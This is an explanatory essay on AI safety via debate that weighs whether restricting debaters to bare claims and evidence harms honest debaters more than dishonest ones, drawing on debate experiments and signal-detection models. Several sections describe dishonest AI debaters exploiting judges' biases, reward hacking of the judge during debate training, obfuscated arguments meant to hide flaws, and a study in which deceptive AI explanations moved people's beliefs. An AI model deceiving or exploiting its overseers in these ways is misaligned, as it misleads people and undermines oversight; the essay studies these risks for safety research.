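# What honest AI debaters lose when analogies, explanation and narrative are banned

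## AI debate and the proposal to allow only claims and evidence

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model, and in some experiments people take the debaters' place. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed the method to address a weakness of ordinary training by human feedback. When a person rates a system's answers, the system can earn a high rating with an answer that looks right but has a flaw too subtle for the rater to find. A second system that is rewarded for finding the flaw may point it out.

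### The game and its central hope

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge names a winner, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge knows neither fact and has no time to look up everything relevant to a holiday. The debaters find these facts for the judge because each gains by raising the point that most hurts the other's case.

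In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, the debaters choose what to defend and may agree. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, so that an honest debater defends the correct answer truthfully and a dishonest debater tries to win with a wrong one. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, and systems trained by debating copies of themselves should gradually become more honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical, and it could be true for some questions and judges and false for others.

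The theoretical case for debate shows how little a debater may need to say. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. Nobody can check the total directly, but Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, and subtracting that from the total gives her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and her opponent, Bob, names a half with a false count. Alice splits that half and Bob chooses again, until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract and test that one number for primality. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opposing debater, the same judge checking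 one system's answer could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Theorists still work from this picture, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes debate as breaking complex questions into simpler claims that a judge can assess directly.

Each move Alice and Bob make is a number or a choice of range, with no explanation to each other or to the judge. These moves are enough because the judge already understands counting, halves and primes.

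### Why designers restrict the debaters

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer would have copies of a language model debate each other and adjust the model towards whatever wins. A judge decides which side wins, since nobody has the true answer to hand. A statement that wins through a quirk of the judge is therefore rewarded as much as one that wins by being right. Buhl and colleagues list among their key assumptions that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. Winning through the judge's systematic errors is judge exploitation, and researchers call it reward hacking when a system learns to do it in training. Irving and colleagues conceded in 2018 that training a superhuman system to be convincing "sounds dangerous".

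Human judges make errors that debaters can exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people one AI-written debate each about a detective story. In most debates one side, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one, used one of four manipulative styles: repeated anchoring on early information, logical fallacies, jargon, or extra length. These styles moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). However, the team kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and none of the four styles had a statistically clear effect by itself. AI judges are exploitable too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model through debate on mathematics problems and concluded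 that hacking the judge is probably the default result unless designers restrict the debaters, as the team did with a word limit.

Even so, judges can do better with debaters who argue freely than with no debate at all. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people about stories they had not read, and they chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. AI judges also became more accurate when the debaters submitted the most persuasive of several drafts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people judging unfamiliar scientific and technical claims. So some of what makes an argument persuasive also makes a true answer easier to recognise, and a designer who strips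 out persuasion risks losing that benefit.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell suggested that people might judge debates better when the debaters keep to calm, factual statements, in which case designers could hold AI debaters to that style. Irving and Askell added that the opposite might be true, and that only experiments could tell. The strictest version of the idea allows only claims and evidence, meaning short assertions with quotations, data or checkable results, and no explanation of why they matter or how to picture them.

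### From free text to a single pixel

A restricted format limits what debaters may say by kind of content, length or structure. Researchers have tried formats ranging from very loose to extremely tight, but many combine several limits, so they can be ranked only roughly by strictness.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) placed few restrictions on debaters, who wrote free text, quoted from a source, and took comments from the judge between turns. A word limit restricts how much debaters can write without restricting the kind of content. Khan and colleagues allowed each debater 150 words a turn for three turns. They also added a tool that marked every quotation matching the story, and told the judge to trust only marked quotations. Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words. A debater can fit an analogy or a short calculation into that space, but probably not both along with a reply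 to the opponent.

A stricter rule limits debaters to short, numbered claims. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe physics debates at OpenAI in 2019 in which each argument had to consist of two to four claims. The claims and the conclusion they supported shared a limit of 250 characters, or roughly forty words. An even stricter rule allows debaters only to quote. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, built agents that could only select sentences from a passage, so they could offer an explanation only if the passage contained one.

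The extreme case is an experiment that Irving and colleagues ran for the original proposal, in which debaters could reveal single facts but not comment on them. It used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw none of it at first. Each debater declared a digit, one true and one false, and then they took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had six. The judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, so both played close to their best. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the one defending the false digit could choose pixels that misled the judge.

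Given six random pixels, the classifier identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it favored the honest debater's digit on 88.9% of the images, even though the scoring counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine possible false digits succeeded. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's web announcement of the paper, offers the intuition that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie.

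One rule of this small game, that debaters declare their digits in advance, helped the honest side. When Irving and colleagues dropped it, so that the liar won whenever the judge settled on any wrong digit, the honest side's share of the six-pixel games fell from 88.9% to 74.4%. Another rule probably hurt the honest side by letting debaters reveal only pixels that belonged to the pen stroke. An honest debater could have refuted "it is an 8" by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rule forbade this. The successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and Irving and colleagues think the rule is the likely reason. So even in a game without speech, a limit on admissible evidence could take away something that the honest side in particular needed.

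The debaters could present pixels without explanation because the judge, a classifier, had already learned to interpret them. It had been trained on many digits with only a few pixels showing, and had learned how strongly each pixel counts for or against each of the ten possible answers. Someone judging a claim in physics seldom has equivalent training. "A floating object displaces its own weight of water" is true and easy to look up, but it doesn't help a reader who cannot see how it bears on the question.

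After its experiment with digits, OpenAI brought language back in a game for human players. The debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel in the whole debate. The honest side says that a small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. The liar answers that the green is a blade of grass. The honest side replies that there should then also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and there is none. From that reply the judge learns what would follow if the lie were true, which no single pixel could show. In informal play the honest side usually won. The debaters relied mostly on talk and saved the pixel to settle the last disagreement.

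### One question answered twice

Barnes and colleagues used a puzzle that shows what a rule of bare claims would remove. An ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in a glass of water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? It stays the same. Under the rule, the honest debater might write:

- The level stays the same.
- A floating object displaces its own weight of water.
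- The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing.
- Melting does not change the weight of the ice.

A dishonest debater might answer:

- The level falls.
- The bubble makes the cube larger.
- The air escapes when the ice melts.
- The meltwater takes up less room than the cube did.

Every supporting claim in both lists is true. A judge who remembers some physics can see that only the first list settles the question. Other judges have no way to connect either list to the water level.

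The rule forbids five devices that could connect evidence to a claim. An explanation shows why an answer is right and how its parts depend on one another. An analogy applies the relations in a familiar case to an unfamiliar one. An intuition pump, a term coined by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a thought experiment designed to prompt an intuitive judgment. A worked example solves a particular case step by step to show how a general rule applies. A narrative arranges evidence as a connected sequence of events, causes and, where people are involved, motives.

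With all five available, the honest debater could write something like this:

> The cube sinks only until the water it pushes aside weighs as much as the cube. The bubble adds size but no weight, so the cube rides higher, just as a boat with a roomy cabin sits no deeper than a cramped boat of the same weight. If 100 grams of ice surrounds a bubble of 20 cubic centimetres, the cube measures about 129 cubic centimetres, of which 100 sit below the surface and 29 above. If the bubble swelled until the ice was a thin shell the size of a football, the shell would float almost entirely in the air, and letting the air out would hardly affect the water. As the real cube melts, the air escapes and the ice turns into 100 cubic centimetres of water, which exactly fills the space the cube took up below the surface.

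The first two sentences explain the point using the boat as an analogy. The 100-gram case is a worked example, the football-sized shell is an intuition pump, and the last sentence is a very short narrative. A judge who follows any one of these has a good chance of seeing why the bubble makes no difference.

But a dishonest debater can use analogies too, and could say, "When a bather climbs out of the tub, the water drops; when the air climbs out of the ice, the same thing happens." The comparison is wrong because the bather's weight leaves the tub with the bather, while the air in the ice weighs almost nothing. Still, it is short and vivid, so a judge may well remember it longer than the honest debater's point about the 100 grams.

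Whether a ban does good therefore depends on how much a device helps each side. Let *h* be the amount by which a device raises the chance of a correct verdict when the honest debater uses it, and *d* the amount by which it raises the chance of a wrong verdict when the dishonest debater uses it. If the two effects simply add, letting both sides use the device changes the judge's accuracy by *h* − *d*, which is also how much more a ban weakens the honest side's case than the dishonest side's. A ban makes judges less accurate if *h* is larger and more accurate if *d* is larger. If the two are equal, the device makes judges readier to accept whatever they read but doesn't change their discriminability, which is their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so designers can ban it without reducing accuracy. The average shift that Liu and colleagues measured doesn't show whether *h* or *d*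 is larger, even for the styles they tested, because it is a single figure fitted to both sides together. Judging a ban on explanation, analogy, intuition pumps, worked examples or narrative requires the same comparison of *h* and *d*.

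## The argument that a ban costs the honest side more

The objection to banning these five devices is that on hard questions *h* is larger than *d*. It rests on four premises:

1. On a hard question, the right answer depends on concepts that the judge lacks.
2. Conveying those concepts takes explanation, analogy, an example or a narrative.
3. A false case depends less on the judge's understanding, because confusion or a familiar misconception serves it well enough.
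4. The claims and evidence that debaters may still use do not make up for the loss.

If all four premises are true, the ban weakens the honest side's case more than the dishonest side's. But each faces a serious objection.

### Whether the judge has to understand

Debate is meant to narrow a dispute to a point the judge can check, and the judge may then not need to understand anything else. Critics and defenders of the method have argued about this using the example of a perpetual-motion machine. An inventor shows a company a box that supposedly produces electricity forever, and an engineer has to argue against it in front of the boss. The engineer says, truthfully, that such machines are impossible, but the boss has never heard this and knows none of the reasons for it. The inventor then plugs in a lamp, which lights up, and the boss finds this far more convincing.

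The defenders answer that the engineer can break the claim into parts: energy changes form, but nothing creates it; electricity is a form of energy; and the box has no endless source of energy, so it cannot supply electricity for ever. The inventor has to reject at least one of these statements, and the debate continues on that one alone. If the inventor rejects the conservation of energy, the engineer can claim that physicists have tested it many times, with results that overwhelmingly support it, and the inventor must again pick something to deny. After enough rounds they should disagree about something concrete, such as the result of a particular experiment. The boss can then run the experiment and find out who was right, but will not have learned why the machine could never work.

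In some fields this is plausible. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes one AI system writing a complicated change to a program while another looks for flaws in it. Their dispute comes down to which version of a software library the live system uses, and the judge can look that up without reading the rest of the change. Irving and colleagues go further and imagine a judge checking a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says one lemma is the first mistake, and Bob defends it. They narrow the dispute until both accept that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice still denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can see that the conclusion follows, so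 Bob wins. Alice can't then attack a different statement, because she has already said that this lemma is the *first* mistake.

Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether people are any good at checking logic in words they do not understand. Another reason for unease is that a finite number of experiments shows only that the machines tested failed. To conclude that no machine can succeed, the engineer needs abstractions such as potential energy and entropy. Without them, the engineer would have to rule out every type of machine separately.

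In *Cat-Belling Problems*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) gives an example of how much work such an abstraction saves. In the 1990s, a man on a mailing list announced a spaceship drive that would produce thrust without pushing anything backwards. He said that weights whirled around inside a ring, that secret "compensators" stopped the forces from cancelling, and that a spreadsheet he would not share proved the drive worked. Yudkowsky answers that every known interaction between particles leaves total momentum unchanged, so a spreadsheet that models known physics correctly would show no change in total momentum. Anyone who understands this knows that the spreadsheet contains an error without opening it. Otherwise they would have to follow the argument through the wheels and compensators, and the inventor could always add another compensator.

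A debate can narrow a dispute to one point that the judge still can't evaluate. Yudkowsky also passes on Carl Feynman's recollection of studying plans for a machine that would run on heat from the air. Carl and his father, the physicist Richard Feynman, worked through the immensely complex drawings and found one component that was supposed to take in warm freon and cool air and give out hot freon and cold air. This is the kind of narrow point a debate should reach. But a judge who knows no thermodynamics may see nothing odd about it until someone remarks that a cup of warm coffee never heats up by cooling the room, and the rule would forbid that remark because it is an analogy.

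The engineer could also cite the scientific consensus, but then the boss would be trusting an authority without checking anything. Nor would this work when an AI system knows things that no human authority has yet accepted. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which reports experiments with code and logic problems, advises designers to find out whether a judge uses a criticism to verify something or just takes it as testimony. Defenders of debate concede that without appeals to authority the argument about the box would be longer and harder to picture, but they expect that unlimited time and explanation could always close the gap between judges and debaters. They may be right, but that doesn't help a designer who has banned explanation.

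A dishonest debater can also keep the debate from narrowing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, which are built so that the opponent can only guess which step contains the flaw. Prover-estimator debate is meant to counter them. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability, and the prover then says whether one of those probabilities is too high or too low. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, an honest estimator can beat any incorrect argument this way. The method gives a weaker assurance that correct arguments succeed, because they must also be stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities do not overturn the conclusion.

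Buhl and colleagues also worry that some true statements may have no compelling deductive argument, while a false one may seem to have one if a debater shifts the meaning of a term between subclaims. The inventor could show that the box "runs by itself" in the sense that nobody touches it, and elsewhere use the same words to mean that it needs no source of energy. A judge who sees only the last narrow dispute would miss the switch. The opponent can expose it through cross-examination, by questioning a copy of the debater that has no memory of the argument so far, but Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate lacks this protection. In an ordinary debate, the honest side would explain the difference between the two meanings.

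The experiments' success rates are weaker evidence on this question than they seem. In many of the experiments, researchers hid a text from a judge who could have understood it, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that this leaves the judge's reasoning abilities intact. When researchers hid nothing, debate did not do significantly better than asking the weak AI judge directly. Carro and colleagues later found that debate helped people judge unfamiliar technical claims, but their debaters were free to explain. The evidence for narrowing is therefore strongest where the judge lacks a fact, while the objection to a ban is about judges who lack a concept. A ban takes nothing from the honest side if no analogy, explanation or narrative could convey that concept anyway.

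### What a false case needs from the judge

The inventor needs very little from the boss, who can see the lamp shining and already believes that a machine that works today will probably work tomorrow, but the engineer needs the boss to learn something new. Irving and colleagues connect this problem with belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by how well it fits prior beliefs rather than by whether it is valid. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob's best reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

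Confusion also helps the liar, because a judge who understands nothing and picks between two answers at random will choose the false one half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* adds that in the worst case judges can decide a debate only when one side has given positive proof of its answer, because they can no longer infer anything from a debater's failure to refute a claim. The honest debater then has to complete a proof, which the liar only has to keep the judge from following.

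But dishonest debaters also explain, draw comparisons and tell stories, and they may do it better because they can invent whatever account suits the judge, without having to fit the facts as an honest debater must. The man with the spaceship drive had no working drive to show, only an animation of the whirling weights and a story about compensators. If he had been limited to stating claims and citing evidence, he could have done little more than assert that the drive produced thrust, since nobody could check his spreadsheet. His critics would have lost the explanation about adding up zeros, but they could still have cited the many experiments in which momentum was conserved. In that dispute the ban would probably have hurt the dishonest side more.

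The electricity box is the opposite case, because the ban hurts the engineer more than the inventor. Suppose the inventor points at the sun, which has shone for as long as anyone can tell. If the rules allow analogies, the engineer can explain that the sun is using up its fuel and will one day run out. Under the ban, the inventor can still mention the sun as a plain fact, and the boss will compare it to the box unprompted. The engineer can reply that the sun consumes hydrogen but can't explain what this has to do with the box. So the premise that false cases need less understanding holds when the falsehood rests on suggestive facts, but looks doubtful when it rests on an elaborate account.

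Liars' skill with these devices shows that *d* is above zero, but not that it is larger than *h*. An honest debater can use the same devices to show what is wrong with a bad comparison, such as the one between the bather and the air bubble. The gain that Khan and colleagues saw from more persuasive drafts can't settle the question for any single device, because it combines the effects of analogy, explanation and well-chosen quotations.

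### What bare claims can replace

A determined debater can fit a good deal of explanation into a list of claims. The engineer's argument about the box consists entirely of short assertions, but it is still an explanation because it shows how the conclusion depends on them. If the rule allows a final line that begins with "so", the honest side loses its analogies and stories but keeps the basic structure of its reasoning. A stricter rule would remove that line too, leaving the boss with three facts about energy and a glowing lamp. How much the honest side loses therefore depends heavily on how strict the designer makes the rule.

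Even the lenient version has drawbacks when the argument is long. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements and a judge who can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge can still reach the right verdict, much as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score. But they suspect that people may make more mistakes this way in practice. An explanation or a narrative gives a reader some way to connect the 100 statements.

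Many questions also require weighing several kinds of evidence, but a debate follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarize all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the considerations add up like numbers, but the researchers are unsure whether it works otherwise. The summary would have to explain how the pieces of evidence bear on one another, which a rule of bare claims forbids. Irving and colleagues also regard legal argument as a useful model for debate because experts explain the details to judges and juries who have no training in the subject.

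Extra rounds of debate seem unlikely to make up for an opening statement that the ban has made harder for the judge to follow. On the code and logic problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals left the judge's score essentially unchanged. The paper does not conclude that rebuttals are useless in training.

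### Putting numbers on the difference

A simple model makes differential cost exact. Suppose each side's case has a certain strength, meaning how convincing a given judge would find it on average, and the judge perceives that strength with some random error. The two errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation *s*. The judge picks whichever case seems stronger. Let the gap be the strength of the honest case minus the strength of the dishonest one. The variances of the two errors add, so the difference the judge perceives has a standard deviation of *s*√2, and

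accuracy = Φ(gap / (*s*√2)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. A ban that costs the honest side more shrinks the gap by exactly the differential cost. The numbers below are illustrative and come from no experiment.

| Situation | Gap | *s* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 1.0 | 1.0 | 76% |
| Ban costs the honest side 0.6 and the dishonest side 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 66% |
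| Ban costs the honest side 0.2 and the dishonest side 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 84% |
| Ban leaves the gap alone but makes the judge's impressions noisier | 1.0 | 1.5 | 68% |
| Ban costs the dishonest side 0.4 more and also adds noise | 1.4 | 1.5 | 75% |

The last two rows matter because a ban may do harm without favoring either side. If judges cannot tell how a claim bears on the question, their impressions of both cases probably become more erratic. The ban can then leave accuracy roughly unchanged even if it hurts liars more than honest debaters.

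The same reduction in the honest side's lead also lowers accuracy by very different amounts on different questions. When the lead is 3.0, losing 0.4 of it lowers accuracy from 98% to 97%. When the lead is only 0.2, the same loss puts the honest side behind and lowers accuracy from 56% to 44%, which is worse than chance. This is also why *h* and *d*, which measure changes in the verdict, add up only approximately, while losses in strength add up exactly.

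A negative gap is a worse problem than noise. Irving and colleagues list a majority vote of several judges as one possible remedy for belief bias, and extra judges do help if their errors are independent. With a gap of 1.0 and *s* of 1, averaging nine judges' impressions raises accuracy from 76% to 98%. But if the judges share a misconception that makes the gap −0.2, averaging lowers accuracy from 44% to 34%, because it cancels the random errors that sometimes led a single judge to the truth.

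Yudkowsky pressed Irving on this in a public discussion in 2026. Yudkowsky accepts that a group of fallible judges can be reliable as long as the majority is right, but doubts that people's errors are mostly random. Yudkowsky asked what property judges need that coin flips lack, if it isn't freedom from bias. Irving called it a good question and said he might need to come back to it. In the model above, judges need a positive gap. They can be biased towards the false answer and still do well if the honest side's case is strong enough to outweigh the bias. If the case needs an explanation to be that strong, adding more judges can't make up for leaving the explanation out.

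### Judging two answers or one

A debate judge compares two answers, but people who use AI systems more often read one answer and decide whether to accept it. The same device can have quite different effects there. Signal detection theory separates two quantities. Discriminability, *d′* ("d-prime"), is how far apart right and wrong answers seem to the judge on average, in units of the noise (*d′* = gap / *s*). The acceptance criterion, *c*, is how far the judge's threshold for accepting an answer lies above the midpoint between the two averages, in the same units. The higher *c* is, the fewer answers the judge accepts, and a negative *c* means the judge accepts too readily.

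If a device makes every answer, right or wrong, seem more convincing by the same amount *b*, then *b* cancels in a debate where both sides use it, because the judge compares (honest + *b*) with (dishonest + *b*). Accuracy is Φ(gap / (*s*√2)) = Φ(*d′*/√2), so it depends only on *d′*.

When the judge sees only one answer, *b* does not cancel out. The judge accepts a right answer with probability Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) and a wrong one with probability Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*). If *d′* is 1 and *c* is 0, the judge accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones. Suppose a device adds half a unit to every answer, right or wrong, and the judge's threshold stays the same. Then *c* falls to −0.5, and the judge accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, although *d′* is still 1. If half of all answers are right, overall accuracy falls from 69% to 67%. If nine in ten are wrong, it falls from 69% to 53%.

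A designer might therefore have good reason to ban such a device where people judge answers one at a time, but none where they judge debates. The balance also depends on which error is worse. Irving and colleagues wrote that, on questions judges can't handle, "honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous". Anyone who agrees may prefer a high *c* even if that means rejecting many right answers. An experiment in which people rate true answers with and without an analogy shows only that the analogy makes them more willing to accept an answer. To find out whether it improves their judgment, the experimenters have to include false answers with analogies too.

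## Explanation: whether being told why helps a judge choose correctly

If the objection to a ban is right, explanation is the device whose loss would hurt the honest side most, because analogies, worked examples and narratives are mostly ways of explaining something. Several experiments show what explanations do for right answers and for wrong ones, which is the comparison of *h* and *d*. But most of them tested a single explanation that nobody contradicted, so their results may not hold in a debate.

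### Assertion, evidence and explanation

An assertion is a claim that something is so, evidence is a reason to believe it, and an explanation is an account of why it is so. In the puzzle of the ice cube with an air bubble, "the level stays the same" is an assertion. Two photographs that show the water at the same mark before and after melting are excellent evidence for it, but a judge can't learn from them why the bubble makes no difference.

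Philosophers of science have long separated proof from explanation. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from laws of nature and the facts of the case. A well-known objection, which goes back to Sylvain Bromberger, uses the example of a flagpole. Anyone can calculate the length of the pole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and the calculation explains the shadow. The same laws let us calculate the pole's height from the length of its shadow, but that calculation does not explain why the pole is that tall. So an argument can prove its conclusion from true premises and still not explain it. Many philosophers have concluded that an explanation must also run from a thing to what depends on it, as from the pole to its shadow.

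A successful explanation leaves the listener understanding why something is so. The philosopher Alison Hills describes this understanding as a group of abilities, which include following an explanation, giving one in your own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. Suppose the ice cube contains a pebble instead of a bubble. The photographs don't help with this question, and someone who has only memorized the first answer will probably say that the water level stays the same again. Someone who understands that a floating object displaces its own weight of water can work out that the level falls. While the cube floats, it displaces enough water to match the pebble's weight as well as the ice's. Once the ice melts and the pebble sinks to the bottom, the pebble displaces only its own volume, which is less.

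An explanation can help a judge by showing which of several true facts settles the question. It can also persuade the judge just by being a good explanation. The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation, which has the most support, from the loveliest, which would provide the most understanding if it were true. People often judge how likely an explanation is by how lovely it is. This may work well enough in ordinary life, but in a debate, a liar has an incentive to build a lovely explanation for a wrong answer.

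### Quotations with and without an argument

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) came close to isolating what explanation adds to evidence. Fourteen experienced writers read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, and were assigned answers to defend to questions about them. They defended each answer with an argument of up to 500 characters and one to three short quotations. Then 194 online workers each had 90 seconds per question to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. They always had the story, sometimes with both sides' quotations and sometimes with both sides' quotations and arguments.

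The researchers had picked wrong answers that were tempting, either to people who had read the story in a hurry or to people who had read all of it. About half of the wrong answers tempted both groups. The published accuracy figures follow this division:

| What the worker saw | Wrong answer tempted both groups | Tempted hurried readers only | Tempted full readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
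| Story and quotations | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding arguments to the quotations then lowered it by 2 to 5 points, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. In terms of *h* and *d*, explanation helped the two sides about equally here, or helped the wrong side slightly more.

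One question was what showed that a space pilot named Si was humble. The right answer was that he did not expect anyone in a fashionable bar to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer was his behavior at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a line in which Si would have preferred something more tangible than a watch, and explained that Si did not care for symbols of prestige. The quotation is real and the explanation is reasonable. A judge needs to know the story better to see that this answer is the weaker one, but does not need any new concept.

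There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Workers typically took 54 seconds with quotations and 57 seconds with quotations and arguments. Two arguments near the length limit would take most people more than half a minute to read, so many workers must have skimmed them or spent less time on the story. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them, often because they found them misleading. Workers who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them. The pay may also have strengthened the arguments for wrong answers. Defending a falsehood is harder, so writers earned 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended and 10 cents for a right one. Nobody told them which answers were right, but after reading the story they could often have guessed.

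In the experiment, every ten extra words of argument also made workers about 1.2 points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ reliably in length. Each extra quotation added 2.8 points when workers saw no arguments and 4.2 points when they did. Debaters allowed to present only evidence could therefore still gain votes by adding quotations.

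Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither side answered the other. They tested this in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), in which new writers attacked the original arguments. The judges were the 16 most accurate of 32 people in a trial run. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. Without arguments, they answered 74.8% of the questions correctly and 17.1% wrongly. With one round of arguments the figures were 72.8% and 20.4%, and after the counter-arguments they were 72.2% and 20.7%. When the researchers changed the payments to reward abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure, about 82% of the definite answers were right, with or without arguments. Arguments made no statistically significant difference to accuracy.

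The follow-up removes most of the time pressure, which was the easiest way to explain away the first result. Two people rated a sample of its arguments for quality and gave higher marks to those for the correct answer. The honest writers had apparently explained their answers better, but this did not help the judges choose correctly. However, the sample covered only four stories, and all the arguments scored above 7 out of 10 on average.

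Neither experiment tested the kind of question that the objection to a ban depends on. In one story from the follow-up, an alien ship carries off a group of people, and the wrong answer is that bounty hunters are waiting for them. The writer defending this answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The best reply was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, a bare claim that a judge with the story at hand can check. Khan and colleagues found a large gain from debate on questions of this type, but their judges could not read the story.

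### When the reasons are false

Parrish and colleagues always gave the judge a true explanation and a false one together. Researchers have to present them separately to see how strong each is by itself. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) did this with news headlines in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Each of the 589 participants rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read feedback from an AI system, and could then change their ratings. About half of the feedback was wrong. One group saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false". The other group saw the label followed by a reason generated by GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model.

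The regression coefficients that the team published imply these average ratings after feedback:

| Headline | Label from the AI | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" (honest) | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True | "False" (deceptive) | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False | "False" (honest) | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False | "True" (deceptive) | 2.39 | 2.64 |

Honest explanations moved ratings towards the truth by 0.15 points on true headlines and 0.07 on false ones. Deceptive explanations moved ratings away from the truth by 0.25 points on both. In this experiment *d* was therefore about twice as large as *h*, whereas the objection to a ban predicts that *h* is larger.

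But the labels had a much larger effect than the explanations. On true headlines, people who read a bare "This is false" gave ratings a full point lower than people who read "This is true". So banning explanation would have removed only a small part of the deception. Bare deceptive labels also had more effect on people who said they trusted AI. Adding an explanation did not reliably change that difference, so a bare assertion from a source people trust can mislead them nearly as well as an argument.

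The comparison between honest and deceptive explanations is also less fair than it seems. Danry and colleagues report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison. More importantly, someone who already suspects that a headline is false has little room to move when an honest AI agrees, and much more when a deceptive AI disagrees. This extra room may explain part of the deceptive AI's advantage. If the judge started with a misconception, the honest AI would have the extra room instead.

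An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), includes a second group, who rated trivia, for a total of 1,192 participants. For trivia, though, adding an explanation to a label had no statistically clear effect in either direction. That result deserves some caution, because at least one of the printed examples has its labels reversed. The statement "The black box in a plane is black" is labelled true and the explanation that the box is bright orange is labelled deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

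People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic were somewhat more inclined to believe a false headline when it came with a deceptive explanation. Scoring well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind did not reliably protect people either.

### What makes an explanation convincing

Explanation would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones if any sentence with "because" in it were enough to persuade a judge. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. People agreed more often when they heard a reason, even an empty one such as needing to make copies. But the empty reason helped only when the favor was small, not when the researchers asked to copy many pages.

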